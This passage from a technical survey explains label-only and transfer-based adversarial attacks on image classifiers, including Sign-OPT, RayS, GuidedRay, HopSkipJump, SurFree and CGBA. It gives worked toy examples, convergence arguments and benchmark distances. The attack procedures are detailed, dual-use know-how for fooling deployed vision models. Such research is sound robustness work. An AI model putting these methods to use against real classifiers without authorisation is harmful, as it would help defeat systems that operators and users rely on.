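An attacker who knew the exact slopes along the same directions would get a squared cosine of $q/n$. For an image with 268,203 values and 200 directions, the cosine is about 0.022 with labels alone and 0.027 with exact slopes, and the label-only attacker could make up the difference by using about 57 per cent more directions. So an attacker already on the boundary loses little by seeing only labels, provided the boundary is smooth enough for the signs to be reliable.

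For a targeted attack, Sign-OPT tries the directions toward 100 training images of the target class and starts with the one that has the smallest radius. On MNIST, it needed about 12,000 queries to match the average L2 perturbation length of 1.51 achieved by Carlini and Wagner's attack with full access to the model. The other label-only attacks in the comparison needed more than 120,000 queries.

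### How fast the search converges

Cheng, Le and colleagues proved that OPT brings the average squared length of the radius's gradient below $\delta^2$ in a number of steps at most proportional to $n/\delta^2$. The proof assumes that this gradient changes gradually with direction and that the binary searches are precise enough. It guarantees that OPT finds a direction where small changes in direction barely change the radius, but the radius there may be far from the smallest.

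The guarantee for Sign-OPT is weaker. After $T$ steps with $q$ directions each, Cheng, Singh and colleagues bound the expected length of the gradient by a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{n}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

The theorem assumes a smooth radius, a bounded gradient, and estimation errors whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The second term in its bound doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. For an image with 268,203 values and an attack using 200 directions, that term is about 19,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size, even though the attack works in practice.

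A stronger result appears in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, from December 2025, which adds momentum to Sign-OPT. Its attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector that accumulates past updates. In each round it estimates the gradient at a point between the current direction and this vector, and then updates both. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the expected gap between the current radius and the smallest one is at most

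$$\frac{g(\theta_0) - g(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_0\|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|_2^2}{\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\gamma_0/L}\;aT\right)^2},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting direction, $\theta^*$ the best one, $\gamma_0$ a positive setting, $L$ a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and $a$ the expected squared cosine from before. The gap thus shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT in the same paper. The number of queries still grows with the size of the image. Since $a$ is roughly $2q/(\pi n)$, the product $aT$ depends on the total number of queries, $qT$, divided by $n$, and testing more directions per step doesn't change this.

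The theorem requires the radius to be smooth and convex, meaning that its value halfway between two vectors never exceeds the average of its values at the two. The boundary radius can't satisfy this unless it is constant, because it depends on a vector's direction and ignores its length. In the toy model, the vector (0.6, −0.8) has a Euclidean radius of 0.140 and (10, 0) has one of 0.233. Halfway between them lies (5.3, −0.4), whose radius is 0.213, well above the average of 0.187. More generally, if lengthening $\theta$ never changes $g$, then

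$$\theta \cdot \nabla g(\theta) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla^2 g(\theta)\,\theta = -\nabla g(\theta).$$

Together these make the curvature along $\theta$ zero. For a convex function, this implies $\nabla^2 g(\theta)\,\theta = 0$, so the gradient is zero everywhere in the region. The theorem may explain why momentum helps, but it doesn't prove that this attack converges at the stated rate.

The case for ARS-OPT therefore rests on its experiments, which include targeted attacks on Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer, an attention-based network, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the average L2 length of the change to the image after a given number of queries. The coarse version draws its random directions on a grid of 56 by 56 colour pixels, which has only 9,408 values.

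| Network | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
| Inception-v4 | ARS-OPT | 65.53 | 24.02 | 12.69 |
| Inception-v4 | ARS-OPT, coarse | 59.15 | 15.37 | 7.38 |
| Swin Transformer | Sign-OPT | 44.91 | 25.27 | 19.95 |
| Swin Transformer | ARS-OPT | 38.85 | 12.99 | 6.96 |
| Swin Transformer | ARS-OPT, coarse | 34.77 | 8.31 | 3.79 |

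On Inception-v4, momentum makes no difference at first and helps moderately later, while the coarse grid helps much more. On the Swin Transformer, momentum alone reduces the final length by almost two thirds. Most of these averages still exceed the L2 bound of 5 from the earlier tests of score-based attacks. The target was always the next class in ImageNet's list, which often puts similar classes side by side. Random targets would therefore probably require larger changes.

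### Searching over signs

Under an L-infinity bound, the argument that good solutions lie at corners also applies to label-only attacks. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) therefore considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attack starts with all entries at +1 and an infinite radius. It flips the signs of blocks in the same order as SignHunter, from the whole vector down to single entries, and keeps a flip if it reduces the radius. For each new direction, it first makes the one-query check at the best radius so far. If the check fails, it drops the direction without a binary search.

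RayS finds the solution to the toy model in two flips:

| Direction | Distance at which the attacker checks | Label there | Radius after binary search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | truck | 0.7 | 11 |
| (1, −1) | 0.7 | truck | 0.1 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | not truck | no search | 1 |

The search takes 23 queries. An attacker who sees the margin and makes the same two flips at a bound of 0.12 needs three queries, one for the starting direction and one after each flip.

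SignHunter uses the scores to decide on each flip, but RayS can reach the same decisions without them. With constant slopes $w_i$ and a starting margin of $-c$, the radius for signs $d_i$ is

$$g(d) = \frac{c}{\sum_i d_i w_i},$$

provided that the sum is positive. Flipping a block increases this sum in exactly the cases in which it increases the margin, so both attacks keep the same flips. RayS needs only one query for a flip that fails, as SignHunter does, but about ten more for one that succeeds.

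The check can reject a good direction if the ray enters the truck region early and leaves it before the old radius. This also limits the guarantee that Chen and Gu give. They show that, with enough queries, a version that flips one value at a time ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. However, one pass over 150,528 values takes at least that many queries, and flipping two values together might still improve the direction.

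Chen and Gu designed and tested RayS for untargeted use. On some defended networks, accuracy under RayS was as much as 28 per cent lower than under projected gradient descent with full access to the network. The Square Attack had a similar advantage on a network with misleading gradients.

### Why a targeted search can fail at the start

The formula for the radius holds only if the sum $\sum_i d_i w_i$ is positive. Otherwise, the target label never appears along the ray and the radius is infinite, so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell which of two such directions is less bad.

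A positive sum can also be too small to reach the target class. With 150,528 slopes of size 0.001 and randomly chosen signs, the size of the sum is typically about 0.39. Closing a gap of 0.7 would then require changing every value by 1.8, but the whole range from black to white is 1. In this model, about 4 per cent of random directions reach the target within that range. If the gap is 2, as it is for truck in the cat picture, fewer than one in a million do.

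RayS first checks pictures at the far end of the range, where every value is 0 or 1 and nothing of the original picture remains. Flipping large blocks produces pictures with a few areas of extreme colour. Such a picture is usually enough for an untargeted attack, which only requires that the model stop returning cat, but a targeted attack requires it to return truck.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, compared untargeted and targeted RayS attacks on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks with an L-infinity bound of 0.03, RayS succeeded on 93.4 per cent of the images within 5,000 queries. When given random target classes, it found no direction that reached the target for any of 1,000 images, even with 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it found one for 41.6 per cent of the images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also address the choice of a first direction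 in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), but only for untargeted attacks.

### Starting directions from target-class images

A photograph of the target class can give a better first guess at the direction. Yuan and colleagues subtract the original image from the photograph and use only the signs of the differences as the direction. They compared these directions with ones made the same way from images of other classes, using 5,000 originals per collection. For each direction, they tested 200 distances between 0 and 1 and recorded whether the target label appeared at any of them.

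| Images | From another class | From the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.48% | 38.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.60% | 11.86% |
| ImageNet | 0.52% | 10.12% |

The target-class photograph raises the chance of reaching the target class on ImageNet almost twentyfold, but nine out of ten directions still miss it. These figures include hits at any distance, so they are not success rates within a norm bound.

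The direction can miss the target class because the signs leave out the sizes of the differences. In the earlier example with top-k scores, the truck photograph differed from the original by (0.5, 0.1), which gives a margin of +0.4. The signs of that difference are (1, 1), and along the ray in that direction the margin is $-0.7 - r$, which is never positive. This problem is specific to searches that consider only sign vectors. An attack that moves along the straight line between the two images avoids it, because the line ends at an image with the target label.

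### Testing many varied candidates

GuidedRay deals with the low hit rate by testing many candidates at one query each. It alters the target-class photograph at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours. It takes the signs of the differences between the result and the original, and tests the direction at a single distance:

$$r_c = \frac{\|x_c - x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

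where $x_c$ is the altered photograph. This is the root-mean-square difference between the two images, so the tested point is as far from the original in Euclidean terms as the candidate is. If the model returns the target label, GuidedRay finds the radius by binary search and continues with RayS. If not, it moves on to another candidate, even though the direction might have worked at a different distance.

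If the attacker in the toy model darkens the truck photograph by 0.2, the difference from the original becomes (0.3, −0.1). Its signs are (1, −1), which is the best direction. At the test distance of about 0.22, the margin is +0.87, so the candidate passes.

Small alterations are less useful because similar directions tend to succeed or fail together. Yuan and colleagues tested sets of 200 candidates on CIFAR-10. When the candidates differed from the first direction in about 3 per cent of their signs, 38.1 per cent of them reached the target, but only 73 per cent of the sets contained a successful candidate. If the candidates had succeeded independently, almost every set would have contained one. When about 43 per cent of the signs differed, the candidates' success rate was only slightly higher, at 40.3 per cent, but 98 per cent of the sets contained a success.

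Yuan and colleagues also report that, on ImageNet, 47.2 per cent of directions taken from unaltered target-class photographs pass the one-query test. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.12 per cent that reached the target at any of 200 distances, since a direction that passes the test reaches the target by definition. The lower figure fits their other results better. With one photograph and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42 per cent of ImageNet images, and the successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average. With ten photographs, the share rose to 75.1 per cent.

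Variation seems to matter more than starting from the target class. On CIFAR-100, RayS did only slightly better when it started from the signs of one target-class photograph, and GuidedRay did much better than either version of RayS. On ImageNet, with a loose L-infinity bound of 0.2, GuidedRay reached the target on 40.2 per cent of images within 5,000 queries. Even with 10,000 queries, it found a direction to the target class for only 42 per cent of images, so most of its failures at this bound probably come from the search for a first direction.

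## Following the decision boundary with labels alone

A label-only attack can start from an image of the target class and move towards the original while staying close to the decision boundary. This is an alternative to comparing distances in different directions.

### A random walk with rejections

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is the simplest method of this kind. In each round, the attacker draws a random change, scales it to a small fraction of the current image's distance from the original, and adjusts it so that the new image is equally far from the original. If the model still returns the target label after this sideways step, the attacker takes a small step straight towards the original and queries again. The attacker rejects any step that loses the target label.

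In the toy model with two input values, the margin is $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$. If the current change is (0.3, 0), a sideways step of 0.06 in one direction leads to (0.294, 0.06), where the margin is −0.06, so the attacker rejects it. The opposite step leads to (0.294, −0.06), which still has the target label. Moving a tenth of the way to the original then gives (0.265, −0.054), where the margin is +0.31, so the attacker keeps that step too.

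The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the target label. The attacker shortens the sideways step if far fewer than half do, and lengthens it if half or more do. They adjust the step towards the original in a similar way, and the attack has converged when that step has shrunk almost to zero.

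The final images are close to the originals. In targeted tests, the median change was larger in norm than with Carlini and Wagner's full-access attack by 16 per cent on MNIST, 5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 32 per cent on VGG-19, an ImageNet network. But the attack needs many queries. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge counted 1.2 million per image in an untargeted test on ResNet-50. An attacker who only wants to fool a person can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, people could clearly recognise a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the model still returned "Dalmatian".

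The attack needs this many queries largely because the input has so many values. In an image with 150,528 values, a random sideways step typically has only 1/388 of its length in the direction that helps most. The attack also makes no use of rejected steps, although each one shows a direction in which the target region does not lie.

### One iteration of HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections as well. Their attacker combines many labels into an estimate of the direction in which the margin rises, and only then moves. Let $x$ be the original image and $n$ its number of values. Round $k$ goes as follows:

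1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find a point $z$ that is almost on the boundary but still has the target label.
2. Draw $B = 100\sqrt{k}$ random probes $u_b$ of length 1, and query the model at each point $z + \delta u_b$. Record $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is the target and −1 if it is not.
3. Add up the probes, each multiplied by its $\phi_b$, to estimate the direction of the gradient.
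4. Move from $z$ in that direction by $\|z - x\|/\sqrt{k}$. If the result does not have the target label, halve the step until it does.
5. Use binary search to return to the boundary. This is also step 1 of the next round.

The basic estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b u_b.$$

The estimate adds the direction of each probe that stays in the target region and subtracts the direction of each probe that leaves it. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate aligns with the true gradient as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, provided that $z$ lies exactly on the boundary.

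The L2 version of the attack steps along $\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$, then moves back in a straight line toward the original. The L-infinity version steps along $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$, then clips the result to the smallest box around the original that preserves the target label.

The probes use most of the queries. For an image with 150,528 values, the binary search takes about 26 queries each round in the L2 version and 35 in the L-infinity version, while the probes take 100 in round 1 and about 650 in round 42. The L2 version therefore completes about five rounds in 1,000 queries and 42 rounds in 20,000.

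Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance divided by $n$, which makes the probes extremely small. At a starting distance of 85, a probe changes each value by roughly 0.0000015, so rounding to 8-bit intensities would erase the change.

### Two probes at the boundary

In the toy model, the point (0.1, −0.1) lies on the boundary. A small move along the probe (1, 1) lowers the margin, so the label is "not target". A small move along (1, −1) raises it, so the label is "target". The estimate is

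$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-1\cdot(1,1) + 1\cdot(1,-1)\big] = (0,-1).$$

The true gradient is (3, −4), and the cosine of the angle between it and the estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. With scores, the same two probes gave slopes of −1 and 7, which were enough to recover the exact gradient. Labels reduce these slopes to their signs, −1 and +1, so both probes now count equally.

The error matters when the step is long. In the first round, the L2 version moves by the full distance of 0.141 to (0.1, −0.241). The line back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.055, −0.134), which is 0.145 from the original. The attack ends the round slightly farther away than it began because it checks only that the step preserves the label, not that the distance falls. In the eighth round, the same estimate would give a step of 0.05 and a new distance of 0.1402, almost the minimum of 0.14. Under the L-infinity norm, (0.1,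 −0.1) is already the best point. The step leads to (0.1, −0.2), and clipping returns it to (0.1, −0.1).

The convergence theorem also requires shrinking steps. Chen and colleagues prove that, for two classes and exact gradients, if the step in round $k$ is $\|z - x\|_2\,k^{-q}$, with $q$ strictly between ½ and 1, the line from the original eventually meets the boundary at a right angle. The attack itself uses $q = ½$, just outside that range, and an estimated gradient. As with OPT's guarantee, a closer point may also exist elsewhere on the boundary.

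On a real image, the estimate is much worse than in the toy model. The formula for estimates from signs also applies here, and it gives a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 probes and 0.05 for 650.

### Correcting for unbalanced labels

Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary. If $z$ lies slightly inside the target region, most probes keep the target label, and the estimate partly depends on which probes the attacker happened to draw. In the toy model, if both probes returned "target", the estimate would be (1, 0) regardless of the slopes.

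HopSkipJump therefore subtracts the average label $\bar\phi$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} (\phi_b - \bar\phi)\, u_b.$$

Two identical labels now give an estimate of zero, which is right, because they contain no information about the slope. If 80 of 100 probes return the target label, the average is 0.6. Each of those 80 probes then has a weight of 0.4, and each of the other 20 has a weight of −1.6, so a probe with the rarer label counts for more. The correction leaves the expected estimate unchanged, since random probes average to zero. Chen and colleagues show that it reduces the variance when the labels are clearly unbalanced.

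### Distances reached by HopSkipJump

Chen and colleagues compared three label-only attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 ImageNet images and random target classes. Each attack started from the same photograph of the target class. The table gives the median distance from the original image.

| Norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
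| L2 | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| L-infinity | Boundary Attack | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| L-infinity | OPT | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

HopSkipJump gets much closer than the Boundary Attack in both norms, although the L-infinity comparison favors it because the Boundary Attack was designed for L2. Its results are still modest for an attacker with a fixed bound, since a median L-infinity distance of 0.091 after 20,000 queries puts fewer than half of the images within a bound of 0.05. With the same number of queries, untargeted HopSkipJump reached medians of 0.84 in L2 and 0.007 in L-infinity, both about 13 times smaller than the targeted medians.

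CIFAR-10 is much easier to attack than ImageNet. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.41 with 5,000 queries and 0.21 with 20,000. Carlini and Wagner's attack averages 0.33 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving at the limit of 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that an arbitrary starting photograph can also trap it in a poor local solution.

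### Better ways back to the boundary

HopSkipJump steps along the estimated normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and then moves towards the original. Even when the estimate is exact, a different step can end closer to the original. In *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) consider a ball of radius $R$ around the boundary point, small enough for its outer half to lie in the target region. The attacker can move to any point in that half and then return towards the original. If the boundary is flat, the best choice is the point where a line from the original is tangent to the ball, in the plane that contains the original, the boundary point and the normal. Their Tangent Attack calculates this point with a formula, so the improvement needs no extra queries. The attacker halves $R$ until the point has the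 target label.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) searches along a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. Every other point on the circle is closer to the original than the boundary point is. If the boundary is a straight line in the plane of the circle, the circle crosses it at the point nearest to the original, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The labels along the arc also change only once, which makes binary search reliable.

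SurFree searches random planes instead of estimating the normal. The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to the boundary point. The line and this direction define a plane, in which the attacker tests a few angles on both sides of the line. If one of these points has the target label, the attacker finds the crossing by binary search along the arc. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction. The distance to the original can therefore fall every few queries, whereas HopSkipJump makes hundreds of queries before each move.

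*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas by estimating the normal from labels, as HopSkipJump does, and using it to choose the plane for the semicircle. Its variant for targeted attacks, CGBA-H, starts at half the angle between the estimated normal and the line to the boundary point, and keeps halving that angle until the point on the semicircle has the target label. It then searches in a straight line towards the original.

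To compare the attacks in the toy model, suppose that the current boundary point is (0.233, 0), that each attacker knows the exact normal, and that any attack that needs a step or radius uses 0.1.

| Attack | New boundary point | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | (0.171, −0.047) | 0.177 |
| Tangent Attack | (0.143, −0.068) | 0.158 |
| CGBA-H | (0.140, −0.070) | 0.157 |
| CGBA | (0.084, −0.112) | 0.140 |

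With two input values, CGBA reaches the best L2 solution in one round. SurFree would too, but only because there is just one plane to search. With 150,528 values, a random plane rarely contains much of the normal. If the line to the boundary point is at 45 degrees to the normal, a typical random plane shortens the change by about three parts in a million. SurFree is much more likely to find a useful plane because it draws its directions from low-frequency patterns.

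For a flat boundary, estimating the normal from $q$ labels gains about $0.64q$ times as much in one update as using a random plane does, so it is the better use of queries if a random plane takes more than about 1.6 of them. SurFree needs at least one query to find the right side and several more for the binary search. This suggests that estimating the normal is worthwhile, although Maho and colleagues argue that it wastes queries. Experiments by Reza and colleagues also support estimating it. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, the median L2 length was 2.49 for HopSkipJump, 1.58 for SurFree and 0.86 for CGBA. There is no equivalent targeted test, because both Reza and colleagues and Ma and colleagues treat SurFree as an untargeted attack.

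Wan, Fu and colleagues (2024) also work on the gradient estimate in *BounceAttack*, using a technique they call Bounce Decomposition. According to a machine-written summary of their conference talk, the attack improves significantly on HopSkipJump, but the summary gives no distances or query counts, so it is weak evidence about targeted attacks.

### Flat and curved boundaries

CGBA works best when the boundary is flat or gently curved, because the semicircle then crosses it close to the nearest point. If the target region is a narrow wedge, the arc leaves it almost immediately, and the new boundary point is barely closer than the old one. CGBA-H works better in this case because it uses the arc only to choose a direction. The Tangent Attack also has a variant for curved boundaries, which replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that is just as tall but narrower along the boundary. This lets the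 attacker keep a fairly long step where a ball would have to shrink.

The two teams disagree about the shape of the boundary in targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues plotted it for five untargeted and five targeted cases, and found it nearly flat in the untargeted cases and sharply curved, with a narrow target region, in the targeted ones. Ma and colleagues found that the ball did better in targeted attacks and the ellipsoid in untargeted ones, and they infer that the boundary of a target class is locally smoother.

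The evidence for strong curvature is better. In the targeted tests of Ma and colleagues, the ball and the ellipsoid performed almost equally on Inception-v3, with mean L2 distances of 25.57 and 25.59 after 10,000 queries, and the ellipsoid did slightly better on Inception-v4. By contrast, CGBA-H beat CGBA by a wide margin (see the next table). Both findings could be correct, because the Tangent Attack depends on the boundary's shape inside a small ball, while the semicircle spans the whole distance to the original.

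Their explanations also conflict on adversarial training. Reza and colleagues suggest that it flattens the boundary, which would explain why CGBA did well against adversarially trained models. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that it can make the boundary more curved, which would explain why their ellipsoid also did well. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which shape to expect, so *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) keeps the semicircle but estimates the curvature during the attack.

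### Distances reached by the geometric attacks

Ma and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the next class in the list as the target. On Inception v3, HopSkipJump's mean L2 distance was 95.3 after 1,000 queries, 52.5 after 5,000 and 30.4 after 10,000, while the Tangent Attack's was 80.3, 42.1 and 25.6 at the same query counts. Across four ImageNet networks, the Tangent Attack's distance after 10,000 queries was 9 to 16 per cent shorter than HopSkipJump's. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were practically equal.

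Reza and colleagues used 1,000 random pairs of original and target-class images on ResNet-50. They report median L2 distances on smaller images, so their results are not directly comparable with the means above.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 63.09 | 31.94 | 16.95 | 7.87 |
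| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA starts badly but later overtakes HopSkipJump. According to Reza and colleagues, this is because the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attack has found a good boundary point. After 20,000 queries, CGBA-H is the only attack here that succeeds on more than half of the images within an L2 bound of 5.

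The comparison gives CGBA and CGBA-H one advantage, because they drew their probes from low-frequency patterns with a sixteenth as many dimensions as the image, while HopSkipJump and the Tangent Attack used their standard forms. In a separate test on 100 images, CGBA-H reached a median of 9.57 after 10,000 queries with a sixteenth of the dimensions and 11.17 with more than half of them. The low-frequency patterns therefore seem to account for only part of CGBA-H's lead.

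The starting photograph matters about as much as the geometry. With one random photograph of the target class, finding the first boundary point took about 20 queries, and the point was at a distance of about 85 from the original. Choosing the best of 50 photographs shortened that distance by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries. HopSkipJump needed more than 1,000 queries to get as close from a random photograph. Choosing among photographs works with any of these attacks but requires a supply of target-class images.

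### Why a short L2 change can break an L-infinity bound

The Boundary Attack, SurFree and CGBA all minimise the L2 length of the change, so they can fail under an L-infinity bound even when a solution exists. In the toy model, the best L2 solution is (0.084, −0.112), whose second value exceeds an L-infinity bound of 0.105. Clipping it to (0.084, −0.105) lowers the margin to −0.03 and loses the target label. Using the full allowance for the first value as well gives (0.105, −0.105), which has a margin of +0.035 and keeps the target label.

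The problem can be more serious with many values. If the original's margin is $-c$ and the slopes $g_i$ are constant, the best L2 change is $c\,g/\|g\|_2^2$. Its largest entry exceeds the smallest sufficient L-infinity bound, $c/\sum_i |g_i|$, by a factor of

$$\frac{\max_i |g_i| \,\sum_i |g_i|}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

The ratio of the best L2 solution's L-infinity norm to the smallest L-infinity norm that would work is 1 when all slopes are equally steep. It is about 3.6 when 150,528 slopes follow a normal distribution around zero, and a few very steep slopes would raise it further. An attack could thus find the best L2 solution and still need more than three times the L-infinity bound needed by an attack that minimizes the L-infinity norm.

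An attack that runs out of queries also leaves traces of the starting photograph in its image. Moving along the straight line to the original shrinks all the differences in proportion, so the pixels that differed most still do. The median distance of 9.47 that CGBA-H reached after 10,000 queries would be 0.024 per value if the change were spread evenly. The attack doesn't force an even spread, so some values may change by far more than a bound of 0.05 allows.

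Low success rates for L2 attacks in tests with an L-infinity bound, such as those of Yuan and colleagues, therefore partly reflect the choice of norm. But switching norms does not fully solve the problem. *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, which introduced SignFlip, describes the label-only attacks of its time as poor under L-infinity bounds even against undefended models. HopSkipJump's L-infinity version changes every input value by the same amount, but it takes the signs of those changes from the same weak gradient estimate. If the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is between 0.02 and 0.05, and the slope is equally steep for every input value, only 51 or 52 per cent of the signs are right.

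## Using a similar model in place of missing scores

Attackers can often download a surrogate model for the same task, whose scores and gradients they can all compute without querying the model under attack. An adversarial example computed on the surrogate may also fool the model under attack, an effect called *transfer*. Attackers can rely on transfer alone or use the surrogate to guide an attack that also uses queries.

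### When a change transfers

In the toy model with two input values, the target's margin was $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$. Suppose the attacker has a surrogate with the margin $-0.7 + 4a - 3b$. The shortest L2 change that reaches the surrogate's boundary is (0.112, −0.084). This change gives the target a margin of −0.028, so the attack narrowly fails. A change 5 per cent longer in the same direction succeeds. In general, if the margins are linear and $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients (0.96 here), following the surrogate's gradient requires a change $1/\alpha$ times as long as the shortest one that reaches the target's boundary.

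The gradients of real networks agree much less. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found cosines close to zero. Untargeted examples computed on one network still fooled another 61 to 95 per cent of the time. In plots for one image, the region where each network gave the correct label had almost the same outline in all five. This may explain the transfer, because a large enough change to the image would leave that region in every network.

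### Why a chosen class is harder

An untargeted example only has to leave the region of the correct class, but a targeted example has to end in the region of one particular class. For a targeted example to work on a second network, both networks must place that class in the same direction and at a similar distance from the original image. When Liu and colleagues computed targeted examples on one network, another network returned the target label for 0 to 4 per cent of the images. Their plots show a flat slice through the space of images, and at most 21 of the thousand labels appeared for any network. Far from the original image, the networks also disagreed about which labels appeared.

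When Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) removed the norm bound in *On Success and Simplicity*, their targeted changes showed recognisable traces of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that many networks learn and people recognise, whereas an untargeted attack can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

A change that works on several networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Liu and colleagues therefore average the target's probability over $k$ surrogates and minimise

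$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i F^{(i)}_t(x')\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x'),$$

where $F^{(i)}_t$ is the target's probability on surrogate $i$, the weights $w_i$ sum to one, and $d$ measures the size of the change. They set $\lambda$ to zero in practice, so nothing in the loss penalised large changes.

They computed examples on four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the target label to 38 to 46 per cent of the images when it was a ResNet, 24 per cent when it was VGG-16, and 11 per cent when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNet figures are probably inflated, because two of the four surrogates were then also ResNets. The changes to the images had a root-mean-square size of about 0.12 per value, which is too large to fit within an L-infinity bound of 0.05 or 0.063.

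### The logit loss

Zhao and colleagues got much higher rates within a bound of 16/255 (about 0.063) by changing the loss and running the attack for longer. They replaced the cross-entropy with the negative of the target's logit, $L = -Z_t(x')$. The derivatives with respect to that logit are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{\partial Z_t} = -(1 - F_t), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial Z_t} = -1.$$

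The surrogate gives truck a probability of 8.7 per cent for the unaltered cat picture, so the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the truck logit has a magnitude of 0.913. Once the probability reaches 99.9 per cent, the magnitude is only 0.001. The corresponding gradient of the logit loss stays constant, so the attack moves the image further into the surrogate's truck region, where the attacked network can differ more from the surrogate and still classify the image as a truck.

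When ResNet-50 was the surrogate and DenseNet-121 the model under attack, cross-entropy and the logit loss had similar success rates after 20 steps (26.9 and 29.3 per cent). After 300 steps, the rates were 42.6 per cent for cross-entropy and 72.5 per cent for the logit loss. Earlier studies had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted transfer.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because a signed step ignores the gradient's overall size. The two losses also point in different directions. The step that lowers the cross-entropy follows

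$$(1 - F_t)\Big[\nabla Z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{F_j}{1 - F_t}\,\nabla Z_j\Big],$$

so it also pushes down the target's rivals on the surrogate, which may not be its rivals on the other model. The logit loss follows $\nabla Z_t$ alone. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) attributes the advantage to the target's margin, which grows quickly at first under cross-entropy but keeps growing under the logit loss. However, Zhao and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the margin directly, did consistently worse than the plain logit.

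The success rate still depends on the target class. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class that the network ranked second for the original image, the attack succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time with the logit loss and 89.9 per cent with cross-entropy. When they targeted the lowest-ranked class, these rates fell to 52.8 and 25.1 per cent.

### Varying the image and retraining the surrogate

Zhao and colleagues also randomly resize and pad the image before each gradient calculation, so that the change can't depend on exact pixel positions. They smooth the gradient and add momentum too. Random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, but neither smoothing nor momentum helped much alone.

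The surrogate can be improved too. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes as surrogates. The table gives targeted success rates for 1,000 ImageNet images with random targets and a bound of 16/255. In the table, 0.1 and 1 are the L2 sizes of the changes used in training.

| Model under attack | Standard surrogate, cross-entropy | Standard surrogate, logit loss | Robust to 0.1, logit loss | Robust to 1, logit loss |
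|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 40.5% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 9.6% | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 10.6% | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ViT | 0.8% | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

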